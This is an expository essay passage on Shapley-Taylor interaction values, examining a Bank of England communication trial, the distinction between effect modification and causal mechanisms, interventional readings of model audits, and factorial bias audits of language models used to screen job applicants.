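Joseph splits both predictions into Shapley-Taylor components at k = 2 and subtracts one set from the other. The starting point cancels, and so does the component for a single trait such as age, because its calculation leaves the treatment unknown and gives the same result for both predictions. The components for pairs of traits normally cancel too, which leaves only those that involve the treatment, t.

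An untreated background sample simplifies this further. Filling in an unknown treatment then means setting it to 0, so learning that an untreated person is untreated changes nothing, and every component with t is zero in the second set. The effect therefore comes entirely from the treated person's components:

effect(z) = (component for t) + the sum, over all traits j, of (component for t and j)

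Joseph calls this the treatment function. The component for t is the same for everyone and equals the average predicted effect across the background sample. The other terms show how far each trait moves a person's effect above or below that average.

In Joseph's simulation, where y = t + t·z₁ + z₁·z₂, the treatment effect is 1 + z₁. With an untreated background sample, a treated person's components are 1 for t and z₁ for the pair (t, z₁). If half of the background sample were treated, these would be 1/2 and z₁/2. The rest of the effect would appear, with the opposite sign, in the same person's components without treatment. A researcher who looked only at the treated person's components would report half of the effect.

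The derivation has a gap because components for pairs of traits cancel only if the treatment takes no part in a three-way interaction. For example, a text might raise scores by one point, but only among people who are both over 60 and on a low income. With an untreated, younger, better-paid person as the background, the index at k = 2 splits that point equally among three pairs, one of which is age and income, so the treatment function adds up to 2/3 instead of 1. Joseph avoids this by using k = 3 in the analysis of a real trial. Researchers can also check the sum against f(1, z) − f(0, z), which they can compute directly with two queries per person.

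The effect is causal only under unconfoundedness, which this algebra does not establish. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded traits, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it. If keen readers choose one text and reluctant readers the other, the model's estimate of the text's effect will include the effect of the readers' keenness. Randomisation prevents this at the start of a trial, but uneven drop-out can bring it back.

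### The Bank of England trial

Joseph's real example comes from Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*. They randomly assigned UK adults to read one of four summaries of the Bank of England's February 2018 Inflation Report, then tested their understanding. Joseph uses two of the four groups. The control group read the Monetary Policy Summary, a technical text without pictures. The treated group read a "relatable summary", which addressed readers as "you", used "rising prices" instead of "inflation", and explained the fall in the pound through the cost of holidays abroad.

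Scores averaged 2.53 out of seven in the control group and 3.80 in the treated group, a gain of about 50%. Joseph gives the sample size as 1,066, but the two groups, of 538 and 628 people, add up to 1,166. Bholat and colleagues report the same group sizes, so 1,066 is probably a misprint.

Joseph trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network to predict scores, and applied the treatment function to each. Four further models estimate the effect itself. One is a causal forest, whose trees look for groups with different effects. The others are "X-learner" versions of the first three models, which predict the score each person would have had in the other group and then model the difference. The table gives the average effect on treated people, followed by coefficients from two Shapley regressions within the treated group, with 95% intervals:

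| Model | Average effect | Coefficient: whole effect | Coefficient: treatment and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.33 (−0.33 to 0.94) | 0.92 (−0.55 to 2.25) |
| Support vector machine | 1.25 | 0.99 (−0.16 to 2.09) | 5.01 (3.57 to 6.68) |
| Neural network | 1.21 | 0.30 (−0.76 to 1.50) | 3.00 (−2.52 to 8.81) |
| Causal forest | 1.19 | 0.24 (−1.38 to 1.76) | 0.21 (−5.73 to 6.22) |
| X-learner, random forest | 1.31 | 0.70 (0.08 to 1.29) | 1.65 (−0.11 to 3.13) |
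| X-learner, support vector machine | 1.40 | 1.52 (0.93 to 2.11) | 2.79 (2.07 to 3.72) |
| X-learner, neural network | 1.32 | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.88) | 2.00 (−0.77 to 4.92) |

The models give fairly similar estimates of the average effect, for which ordinary linear regression gives 1.33, but different estimates of who benefits. Joseph concludes that three of the seven learned a reliable distribution of effects: the plain support vector machine and the X-learner versions of the random forest and the support vector machine. That count relies on a one-sided test, since the interval for the plain support vector machine includes zero.

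In all seven models, the estimated benefit of the relatable summary is greater for older people. In the two support vector machine models, which Joseph trusts most on this point, the benefit rises with age and levels off between 60 and 70. Their curves cross zero, which marks a typical benefit rather than no benefit, at about age 41, the average in the control group. Because the summary's design drew on everyday experience, Joseph suggests that life experience makes it more effective, up to a point, and that younger audiences may need something different.

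### How firm the age pattern is

The coefficient of 5.01 looks like strong support. Joseph reads it to mean that the model captured a real relation with age but underestimated its strength by a factor of about five, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its height.

There is a less flattering explanation. The regression covers only people who read the relatable summary, and contains nothing but the treatment-and-age component and an intercept. Older people may simply do better on such a test, whatever they read. Joseph even cites a review in which age mostly goes with greater knowledge of monetary policy. Say that scores rise by 0.04 points per year of age in both groups, and that the benefit of the relatable summary rises by a further 0.01. A model that had learned the benefit perfectly would then have a coefficient of

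(0.04 + 0.01) / 0.01 = 5

If the benefit did not vary with age and the model's slope of 0.01 came from noise, the coefficient would still be 4. So this regression cannot distinguish a benefit that grows with age from scores that grow with age. A regression on both groups that also included the component for age alone could distinguish them. The coefficients for the whole effect have the same weakness, because they also come from a regression that uses only treated people and omits everything else that affects scores.

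Joseph also compares the treatment-and-age components of the youngest and oldest fifths of the sample, and finds a clear difference in all seven models. But these components are outputs of the fitted models, so a slope that a model learned from noise would also produce a clear difference. The seven results are not independent confirmations, because all the models were trained on data from the same people.

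Uneven drop-out adds to the doubt. About 86% of those who started with the relatable summary finished the experiment, compared with 78% of those who started with the technical one. Bholat and colleagues found that the remaining groups still matched on age, gender, income and region. But if the young people who gave up on the technical text would have scored worst, those left in the control group would have unusually high scores, and the relatable summary would seem to help the young less than it really does.

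The sample is also small for this purpose. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, simulated studies of 47,770 people, about forty times as many as in Joseph's two groups. In one scenario, a healthy diet lowered the odds of death by 25% among men and 30% among women. A logistic regression that included the correct product term detected this difference in only 28% of the simulated studies. Shapley values from boosted trees, which were not given the product term, pointed in the right direction in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. When the reductions were 25% and 35%, the figures were 83% and 99%. These results for deaths do not carry over directly to test scores, but a modest age difference among 1,166 people would be hard to establish by any method.

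### From a varying effect to a channel

Even if a larger trial confirmed the age pattern, the researchers would have assigned only the summaries at random, not the readers' ages. This case fits a distinction that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele drew in 2009 between effect modification and causal interaction, either of which can occur without the other. Effect modification means that the effect of one intervention differs between groups of people, whereas causal interaction means that changing one intervention would alter the effect of a second.

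Suppose the relatable summary adds two points for people with a mortgage, who follow interest rates closely, and one point for everybody else. If 20% of younger and 60% of older people have a mortgage, the average benefit is 1.2 points among the young and 1.6 among the old. Age modifies the effect, but making somebody older without changing their mortgage status would not change their benefit. A model with age but not mortgage status among its inputs assigns the difference to the interaction between treatment and age. If the researcher adds mortgage status and the model learns the true pattern, the marginal component for treatment and age falls to zero. The result therefore depends on what the researcher recorded, and the trial's background questions did not cover home ownership.

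If the treatment is randomly assigned and the model is accurate, the Shapley-Taylor component for treatment and age estimates effect modification. It would estimate a causal interaction only if age were also unconfounded given the other inputs.

Showing a causal channel requires more than showing an interaction. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, define a causal mechanism through the direct effect of a treatment and its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. Here, the summary would have to change that variable, and the variable would have to change the score. Life experience cannot be the intermediate variable because readers acquired it before they saw the text. The nearest candidate is something that happens during reading, such as recognising one's own situation in the examples, but nobody measured that.

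Joseph is far from alone in moving from varying effects to mechanisms. Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, went through the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals. Of 222 quantitative articles, 125 reported how an effect varied between groups, and 82% of those treated the variation as evidence about a mechanism. Fu and Slough show that this inference needs an exclusion assumption. For the Bank's summary it can be put like this:

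benefit at a given age = (part that works through lived experience) + (part that works in other ways)

If the benefit rises with age, at least one part must vary with age. The rise is evidence for lived experience only if the second part stays the same at every age. Short sentences or familiar words, for example, would have to help readers of all ages equally. Joseph does not defend this assumption, and it seems unlikely to hold.

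Even with the exclusion assumption, a second problem arises when the measured outcome is a non-linear function of what the treatment changes. A test score is probably such a measure, because a reader gets a question right only when their understanding passes some threshold. Suppose understanding is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each age group, the mean is −2 among the young and −0.5 among the old, and a correct answer requires a value above 0. A summary that raises everyone's understanding by 1 then lifts correct answers from 2% to 16% among the young, and from 31% to 69% among the old. The measured benefit is much larger for older people, although the summary improved understanding equally in both groups.

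A missing interaction isn't conclusive either. Fu and Slough point out that a mechanism may work equally well for everyone, or that the chosen trait may be unrelated to it. Even if the age curve had been flat, lived experience could still have been a mechanism.

The trial suggests a more mundane route. Readers in the original study answered five questions about the content and two that required them to apply it, and the average results on these seven questions add up almost exactly to Joseph's scores. In one applied question, a friend spends £100 a week on groceries and needs to budget for next year. The relatable summary explained 2% inflation as the rise in the price of a £100 basket of goods. The share of correct answers to this question rose from 26.5% to 58.3%, and that increase accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. Some readers may have understood inflation better, while others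 may have found the answer in the text.

Bholat and colleagues also found that the relatable summary helped people who rarely read economic news more than those who read it every week. That could mean the summary makes up for missing knowledge, which is a different explanation from Joseph's. But they warn that the result may be spurious because they made many comparisons. Anyone who infers causal channels from interactions would have to accept both explanations or find a reason to prefer one.

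### What Joseph actually claims

One reply is that Joseph does not claim to have proved a channel. Joseph's stated aim is to measure how effects vary and "to potentially identify treatment channels". Joseph writes that the interactions "may allow for the testing of hypotheses" and that the results "could suggest" a role for life experience. Joseph also describes the framework as independent of any particular identification approach, and leaves other settings, including those with omitted variables, to future work.

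This reply answers the charge of overclaiming and suggests a sensible use of the method. A researcher who tested only a straight-line interaction would miss a curve that levels off between 60 and 70, and seeing that curve can prompt a better experiment. Effect modification is also useful in itself. If the Bank could send the relatable summary to only half of its audience, it would want to know who gains most and would not need to know why.

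But some of Joseph's suggestions require more than that. The advice that younger people may need a different kind of text makes sense only if the current one doesn't work for them for a reason that a new text could address. The hope that treatment functions will help apply trial results elsewhere also depends on causes. In a country where young people are as likely as older people to have mortgages, the age curve from the mortgage example would give wrong predictions.

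### Experiments that vary the treatment

A more direct way to find out how a text works is to change one part of it at a time. The Bank's researchers and their partners did this in a follow-up, which Ter Meer, Broughton and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information*, present. They took the technical summary and the Bank's simpler Visual Summary, produced each with and without pictures, and kept all four versions to the same length. Average scores out of five were:

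| | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical wording | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| Simple wording | 2.43 | 2.50 |

Simple wording added about 0.3 points and pictures about 0.1 or less, and only the gain from wording was statistically significant. The follow-up also compared a relatable summary with an ordinary one of the same length (425 words) and a similar reading level. The relatable summary scored 2.67 and the ordinary one 2.25. In the first trial, the relatable text was less than half as long as the technical one, so its brevity might have explained the result. That now looks unlikely, because the shortened ordinary summary scored lower than the full-length one (2.25 against 2.50).

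These comparisons are better evidence of why the relatable summary works than the age curve is, because the researchers controlled what differed between the texts. But they do not isolate lived experience, because the relatable version combined personal pronouns, familiar words, everyday examples and an interactive chart of regional unemployment. The chart probably contributed little, as only 9.9% of readers in the first trial used it. Bholat and colleagues call for experiments that separate the other parts.

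To test Joseph's idea, researchers could write two relatable summaries of equal length and difficulty, one with examples familiar to older people, such as pensions and savings, and one with examples familiar to young people, such as rent and first jobs. They would then assign the summaries at random within each age group. If the effect comes from familiarity with the examples, each age group should do better with its own version. If older people gain more from both versions, something else about age is responsible.

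Researchers could also ask people, after they read the summary, whether they recognised their own situation in it, but should not add the answer to the model as another trait, because the summary may have changed it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* explains that conditioning on a variable measured after treatment can bias the results. Estimating a causal path through such a variable requires further assumptions about what else affects both the variable and the score.

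### Newer methods for varying effects

Two methods from 2026 apply Shapley values to causal questions, and neither supports a stronger claim about channels. In *B-SLIM*, Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026) divide the outcome into a flexible part, which predicts how patients would fare in general, and a simple formula for the effect of treatment:

effect = α + the sum of (βⱼ × trait j) + the sum of (βⱼₖ × trait j × trait k)

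The formula resembles Joseph's treatment function, with straight lines instead of curves. Each product of two traits corresponds to a three-way interaction between those traits and the treatment. A trait's Shapley value can be calculated directly from the coefficients. Because the model estimates general prognosis separately, a trait that is only associated with better outcomes is less likely to be mistaken for one that changes the treatment's benefit. This confusion arises in Joseph's treated-only regressions.

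Balci and colleagues applied the model to two randomised trials of the diabetes drug canagliflozin, with 5,018 patients for training and 3,004 for validation. The outcome was the change over a year in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Race contributed most to differences in the drug's effect, followed by starting blood sugar and age. The drug lowered blood sugar more in patients who started with higher levels and less in older patients. The estimated reduction was also larger in Black or African American participants than in White participants. Balci and colleagues call these results evidence of effect modification. Interpreting them as causal channels would make little sense, since a race category on a form cannot be the route by which a drug lowers blood sugar.

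The simple formula makes the results easy to read but can make wrong results look certain. In simulations with 3,000 people where the true effect followed a steep S-shaped curve, the method's 95% intervals for individual effects contained the truth only about 40% of the time, compared with about 97% when the formula matched the truth.

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, consider studies that did not randomise treatment. They warn that Shapley values for estimated treatment effects pick out effect modifiers and can miss confounders, the variables that influence both who gets treated and their outcomes. This is because the treatment function subtracts one predicted outcome from the other, which cancels anything that shifts both equally. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for everyone, from 20% to 10% in mild cases and from 60% to 50%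 in severe ones. Half of the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 80% of these but only 20% of the mild ones. Deaths then come to 42% among treated patients and 28% among the others, so the drug appears to raise the risk by 14 points instead of lowering it by 10. Severity causes this entire 24-point error, but its interaction with treatment is zero because it raises both predicted outcomes by the same 40 points.

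ConfoundingSHAP therefore uses a different value function. For each set of variables, it adjusts for that set alone, takes the difference between treated and untreated patients, and subtracts the effect estimated with all variables. The Shapley values divide the unadjusted estimate's bias among the variables. In the example, severity would receive all 24 points. In simulations with 17 variables, the five true confounders received the largest values. On data from a randomised HIV trial, all values were close to zero, as they should be.

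A variable can receive a large value without causing the outcome. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe a variable that does not appear in the models of treatment and outcome but reflects a common source of the variables that do. Adjusting for it removes bias, so its value can be large. The method also treats the estimate adjusted for all recorded variables as the truth. If doctors had judged severity by sight and not recorded it, ConfoundingSHAP would have had no variable to assign the 24 points to, and an auditor could have mistaken the low scores for evidence that the comparison was fair.

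## The case that the scores show causes inside the model only

The researchers in the Bank of England trial could not assign readers an age, so the age pattern has many possible explanations. An auditor of a predictive model, by contrast, can change the age entered on an application form and compare the outputs. Some researchers hold that the scores have causal meaning only in this sense. On their view, components measure how the entries on a form affect a program's output, and contain no information about how age, income or race affect people's lives.

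### Typing in a value as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true attributes from the values entered into the program. The program computes its output only from the entered values, so they are the output's only direct causes. Normally the true attributes determine the entries. When an auditor overwrites an entry, it no longer depends on the true attribute, so it is no longer correlated with the rest of the file. For example, typing in a higher income does not change the applicant's debts or postcode. The other entries and their correlations with one another stay the same.

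In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x instead of merely observing that value. Suppose an auditor takes files at random from the background sample and overwrites the entries in a set S with one applicant's values. Then

average output under do(entries in S = applicant's values) = average of f(applicant's values on S, background person's values elsewhere)

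The right-hand side is the marginal value function, so F(S) is the result of an experiment that the auditor can run. The equation holds whether education raises income, income pays for education, or family wealth affects both. The conditional value function measures something different, because people who already have the applicant's income also tend to have different debts from the population as a whole.

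Janzing and colleagues also compare marginal and conditional scores numerically on linear models. They define an input's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the average, and find that marginal scores come closer to it than conditional ones. This cannot settle the dispute, because that formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The argument about interventions holds without this comparison.

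Every Shapley-Taylor component adds and subtracts values of F, so under the marginal rule it measures a causal effect on the output. At k = 2, a single component is easier to describe than an ordinary Shapley value because it is the difference between the results of two experiments. An ordinary Shapley value averages many such differences, and there may be no change to a file that would shift the output by that amount.

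Sarpong and Commey also describe the marginal rule as an intervention, but warn that most attribution methods produce associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The two statements are compatible if the intervention changes an entry in the application rather than the applicant's circumstances. Someone who gets a pay rise may also pay off debts and move house, so their next application will differ in several entries. Predicting the model's output for that application requires assumptions about the world that aren't needed to predict the effect of changing one entry.

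### Quantitative input influence

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper already contained their ideas, at least implicitly. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace one input in every file with a random draw from that input's own distribution and record what changes:

influence of input i = Q(real files) − Q(files with input i randomised)

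The quantity Q can be one person's result, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. In one example, a moving company's hiring model uses gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model approves 20% of women. Randomising the women's gender leaves that figure unchanged, but randomising their lifting ability raises the number hired by 20%. The low approval rate therefore comes from the lifting input, although looking only at correlations would suggest that gender also contributes.

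Datta and colleagues tested the measure on census data, training four kinds of classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained each one twice, with and without gender among the inputs. The influence in this table is the share of predictions that depend on the gender entry, in the sense that a random replacement would change them:

| Classifier | Correlation with gender (gender included) | Correlation (gender left out) | Influence (included) | Influence (left out) |
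|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |

The correlations hardly differ between the two versions of the classifier, so an auditor could not use them to tell which version had gender as an input. The influence scores do distinguish the two. But zero influence does not rule out a gender disparity, since the table also shows that predictions made without gender as an input are almost as strongly associated with gender as those made with it.

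*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines two kinds of null importance. An input has functional null importance if changing it never changes the model's output. It has marginal statistical null importance if it is statistically independent of the response, and when the response is the model's output, this condition is demographic parity. In the classifiers trained without gender, gender has functional null importance but fails demographic parity. An auditor who reports a zero should say which kind of null importance it refers to.

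The measure can show which inputs produce a gap between groups. In an income classifier that had sex as an input, randomising marital status reduced the gap between men and women by about 0.09, more than randomising sex did (0.07). In a classifier that predicted arrests, randomising people's history of drug use widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08. The model's use of drug history therefore made the gap smaller, although an auditor might have suspected it of causing the gap because it was correlated with race.

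An entry's influence on one person's output is the change in that output when the entry becomes known last, after all the others, while its single Shapley-Taylor component at k = 2 is the change when it becomes known first. In a model with two inputs, an input's influence therefore equals its single component plus the pair's component.

The difference matters in another example from Datta and colleagues, a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. For an applicant who is young and poor, randomising either age or income alone changes nothing, so both influences are zero. If half of the background sample is old, half is rich, and the two are independent, the Shapley-Taylor components are −1/4 for age, −1/4 for income and +1/4 for the pair. In the census data, too, more than half of the 19,537 people examined had predictions that no single input influenced. Datta and colleagues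 therefore randomise sets of inputs together and average the results with the Shapley value, which has no separate term for the pair.

### What a non-zero pair component proves

The argument about interventions extends to pairs. Suppose a model does not combine income and postcode, so its output is the sum of one part that ignores income and another that ignores postcode. Under the marginal rule, making income known cannot change the average of the part that ignores it, because the values filled in for unknown entries do not depend on income. That part cancels out of the discrete derivative, whatever else is known, and so does the part that ignores postcode. A non-zero pair component therefore shows that, for at least some files, the effect of changing one entry on the model's output depends on the other.

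In VanderWeele's terms, this is a causal interaction and not just effect modification, because the auditor can set both entries.

The conditional rule does not guarantee this. In the earlier file where the postcode is always a copy of the late-payment record, the model uses only late payments, but the conditional component for the pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. An auditor who read this as an interaction would wrongly accuse the lender of combining the two inputs.

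A pair component of zero does not show that the model keeps the two inputs separate, because positive and negative cases can cancel. This happened when the auditor used a mixed background sample for the lender that used group membership. The earlier cautions about third inputs at k = 2 and about the choice of output scale also apply to non-zero components.

### Proxies, and entries that cannot move separately

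If a lender leaves race out of its model, an auditor has no race entry to change but can still test which entries produce the gap between racial groups. Datta and colleagues consider this the right way to identify proxies that matter. Querying the model cannot show why an entry predicts default. For example, it cannot show how much of the weight on debts reflects a trait left out of the model, as part of it did in the lending model trained on debts alone.

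Other entries exist but cannot change independently. Suppose the lender's software calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the form. If an applicant has debts of $20,000 and an income of $50,000, the ratio is 0.4, and no file can combine those two amounts with a ratio of 0.6. An auditor with direct access to the model could enter all three numbers, but the result would describe a file that the lender will never receive. One solution is to treat only the raw entries as players. If the auditor also wants a score for the ratio, the ratio has to share a single score with debts and income.

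The auditor can at least submit an unrealistic file, such as the one for the under-16 with a driving licence. The output shows how the program treats that file, though this may not be very useful.

### Varying several attributes at once

An auditor who suspects an interaction can test for it directly, without calculating Shapley values. In a factorial experiment, the auditor chooses several attributes, assigns their values randomly and independently, submits the resulting applications and compares average outputs. This is easier with a program than with a person, who may remember earlier versions of an application. A program can score every version and cannot drop out. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 versions of each application, but with random assignment the auditor can test only a fraction of them.

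There are two common ways to measure an interaction in such data. The conventional one is the four-term difference used throughout this subject. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose another, the average marginal interaction effect. For attributes A and B, and a reference application,

interaction effect = (effect of changing both) − (average effect of changing A) − (average effect of changing B)

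Here the effect of A is averaged over the values of B in the experiment, and the effect of B is averaged over the values of A. The conventional measure of A's effect instead holds B at its reference value.

Take the lender whose model uses group membership g and high debts d, F = 0.10 + 0.05g + 0.20d + 0.15gd, and suppose that two coin tosses decide g and d on each application. Changing both raises the predicted risk by 0.40. Changing g raises it by 0.05 without high debts and by 0.20 with them, or 0.125 on average. Changing d raises it by 0.20 or 0.35, or 0.275 on average. The two averages add up to 0.40, so the average marginal interaction effect of "both" relative to "neither" is zero. The last column of the table gives the Shapley-Taylor component for the pair, with the same mix of applications as the background sample:

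| Application | Predicted risk | Conventional interaction, relative to "neither" | Average marginal interaction effect, relative to "neither" | Shapley-Taylor pair component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| g only | 0.15 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.0375 |
| d only | 0.30 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.0375 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0375 |

Each average marginal interaction effect is the difference between the application's Shapley-Taylor component and the reference's. With two attributes, this holds for any model under the marginal rule, because the starting point cancels. With more attributes, assigned independently, it holds for pairs if k is at least 3. At k = 2, the pair components also include shares of the larger interactions.

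Egami and Imai's main argument for their measure is that the choice of reference does not affect comparisons. If "both" becomes the reference, "g only" is still 0.075 below "both" and "neither". The conventional interaction would then be 0.15 for "neither" and zero for everything else. This consistency matters for attributes such as occupation or ethnicity, where no category is a natural reference. But their measure does depend on the mix of applications. If only 20% of them had high debts, the effect of "both" relative to "neither" would be 0.045 instead of zero.

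The conventional measure is probably better for two yes-or-no attributes. Its value of 0.15 is the extra weight the model gives to high debts in group 1, which a complainant would want to know. The new measure, by contrast, gives zero for "both".

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have run many such tests on language models that screen job applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a telephone interview. They used 6,006 real job advertisements and created four pairs of applicants for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. That makes 24,024 pairs per model. To study gender, they crossed it with race and compared 48,048 pairs of men and women in 13 of the models. These are some of the differences in invitation rates, in percentage points:

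| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

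Only the oldest model favoured White applicants or men. Of the 13 newer ones, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, and the other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first reversed the bias and then reduced it, but their experiment did not vary the training, so it could not test this explanation.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. For GPT-oss-120b, the racial gap was only 0.16 percentage points, yet the two applicants received different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. The White applicant advanced in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. Some of these differences may come from particular names and others from noise, since language models can give different answers to identical requests even at settings meant to prevent it. Submitting each application twice would show how much is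 noise.

Gao and colleagues report the gaps by race and by gender but not the interaction between them, though their design would allow them to calculate it. An earlier preprint, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), suggests why the interaction could matter. A GPT model scored about 361,000 randomised résumés and gave higher scores to women, whatever their race, but lower scores to Black men. An audit of race alone would have averaged the lower scores of Black men with the higher scores of Black women.

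*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests the interaction directly, though not with résumés. Six models played job seekers from four racial groups and two genders, and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used subtly exclusionary language, interest was lowest among the Black personas, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. The tests found no interaction between race and gender (p = 0.62 for inclusive and 0.21 for exclusionary language), but with 120 ratings per group, they could easily have missed a small one.

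In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and wording such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five language models each estimated a salary for every version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert.

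The male versions received a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, and also within every racial group. Differences by race were less consistent.

To find out which cues mattered, Keita and colleagues ran a smaller factorial experiment with 300 résumés. They combined male and female headers (name, title and pronouns) with male-coded and female-coded wording, and tested four models in both roles. Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, and a male header raised it in four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

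The header effect and the wording effect add up exactly to the whole gap, but they would do so even if the two cues interacted. Each combination occurs equally often, and in a balanced design with two yes-or-no attributes the sum is always exact. It was exact in the loan example, where the model had an interaction of 0.15. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the header's effect under the two kinds of wording.

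Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini invited women more often than men, while Keita and colleagues found that, as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated $899 more for men. Both results can be right, because the studies measured different outputs and changed different cues. Neither supports the general conclusion that the model favours women. An employer would need to test the model with its own prompt, its own kind of résumé and the decision it wants to automate, and repeat the test after changing models.

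### What a name can signal

Both studies changed text rather than anybody's race, and the text may convey several things at once. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. If a model favours names common in wealthy families, and those names are mostly White, the measured gap between White and Black names will include a preference about class. "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married, and marital status affected the salary estimate in one of the five models. Language models also split some names into more pieces than others, which can alter their answers.

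Using many names reduces the influence of any individual name's peculiarities. In the study by Keita and colleagues, each group had between 670 and 1,452 different full names, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes an experiment with 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Men and women of the same racial group share surnames in that experiment, so surnames cannot explain a gender gap. But adding more names does not remove what a group's names have in common. If Black-coded names on average suggest a poorer background, averaging over a thousand of them will not remove that suggestion.

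The comparison group may also be less clear than its label. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each version was meant to represent. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Some of the measured racial differences may therefore be between résumés that signal a race and résumés that do not. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes résumés without any name as a control, which revealed two effects that comparing two names would miss. One model scored an underqualified applicant lower whenever the résumé had a name that signalled gender or race, whichever gender or race it was. Another scored a well-qualified applicant higher with such a name.

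A factorial design can separate some of these signals. The auditor could cross Black-coded and White-coded names with explicit signs of family background, such as a scholarship for low-income students, and check whether the racial gap persists at each level. The model might still infer other things from the name, but which inference it makes hardly matters to an applicant who loses an interview because of their name. The experiment establishes that the name changed the decision, and *Bias in the Tails* is right to treat "Black" and "White" as shorthand for name signals, not as the race of real people.

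### From findings to remedies

On this view, an audit can report that replacing a White-coded name with a Black-coded one changed a model's invitation rate by a certain amount, on these résumés and with this prompt. It can also report that high debts raise the predicted risk more when the recorded group is "group 1". Anyone with access to the model can check both statements. But the audit cannot conclude that debts cause default, that the groups differ for a particular reason, or that the gap would disappear if people's circumstances changed.

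Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, object that this leaves out what people need to know. They study partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one input varies and the others keep their background values. The plot's height is the marginal value of F for a single input, so their criticism also applies to Shapley-Taylor components.

In a simulation of 2,000 job seekers, age and gender affect both a person's experience and whether that person applies at all. 23% of one gender apply, compared with 63% of the other. The chance of an interview rises with experience, and it also rises with age for one gender but falls with age for the other. If a model uses only experience, an auditor who varies the inputs will find only an effect of experience. The auditor will not learn why experience differs between the genders, and the audit data will not include people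 who never applied.

Hansen and Loftus conclude that using any such method in black-box audits is questionable. That goes too far, because their second model includes age, gender and the interaction between them, which a pair component or a factorial test could reveal. But their objection holds for the model that uses only experience, where the remedy depends on facts about the world. An employer might give experience less weight if the missing experience results from earlier discrimination, or advertise differently if few people of one gender apply.

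Even a remedy that changes only the model can have effects that the scores do not predict. Datta and colleagues infer from their influence measure that an income classifier would be fairer if it did not use certain inputs. Yet randomising sex in a finished classifier noticeably reduced the gap between men and women, but training new classifiers without gender left the correlation with gender almost unchanged. The new classifiers could get much of the same information from the remaining inputs.

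The moving company faces a similar problem. A randomised test can establish that its model rejects women because of the lifting entry. The company may have a legal defence if the job requires heavy lifting, but it would need evidence about the work to show this. If trolleys could replace most of the lifting, buying them might open the job to more women than any change to the model, but the company could not learn this by querying the model.

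## The case for drawing a causal model first

The moving company's question about trolleys is about the world, as are most questions about channels. Many researchers in causal inference hold that scores alone cannot answer such questions, because the answer depends on which variables affect which others. They want the auditor to draw a causal graph before calculating anything. This is a diagram of those relations, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. An auditor who leaves out an arrow is also assuming that one variable does not directly affect another.

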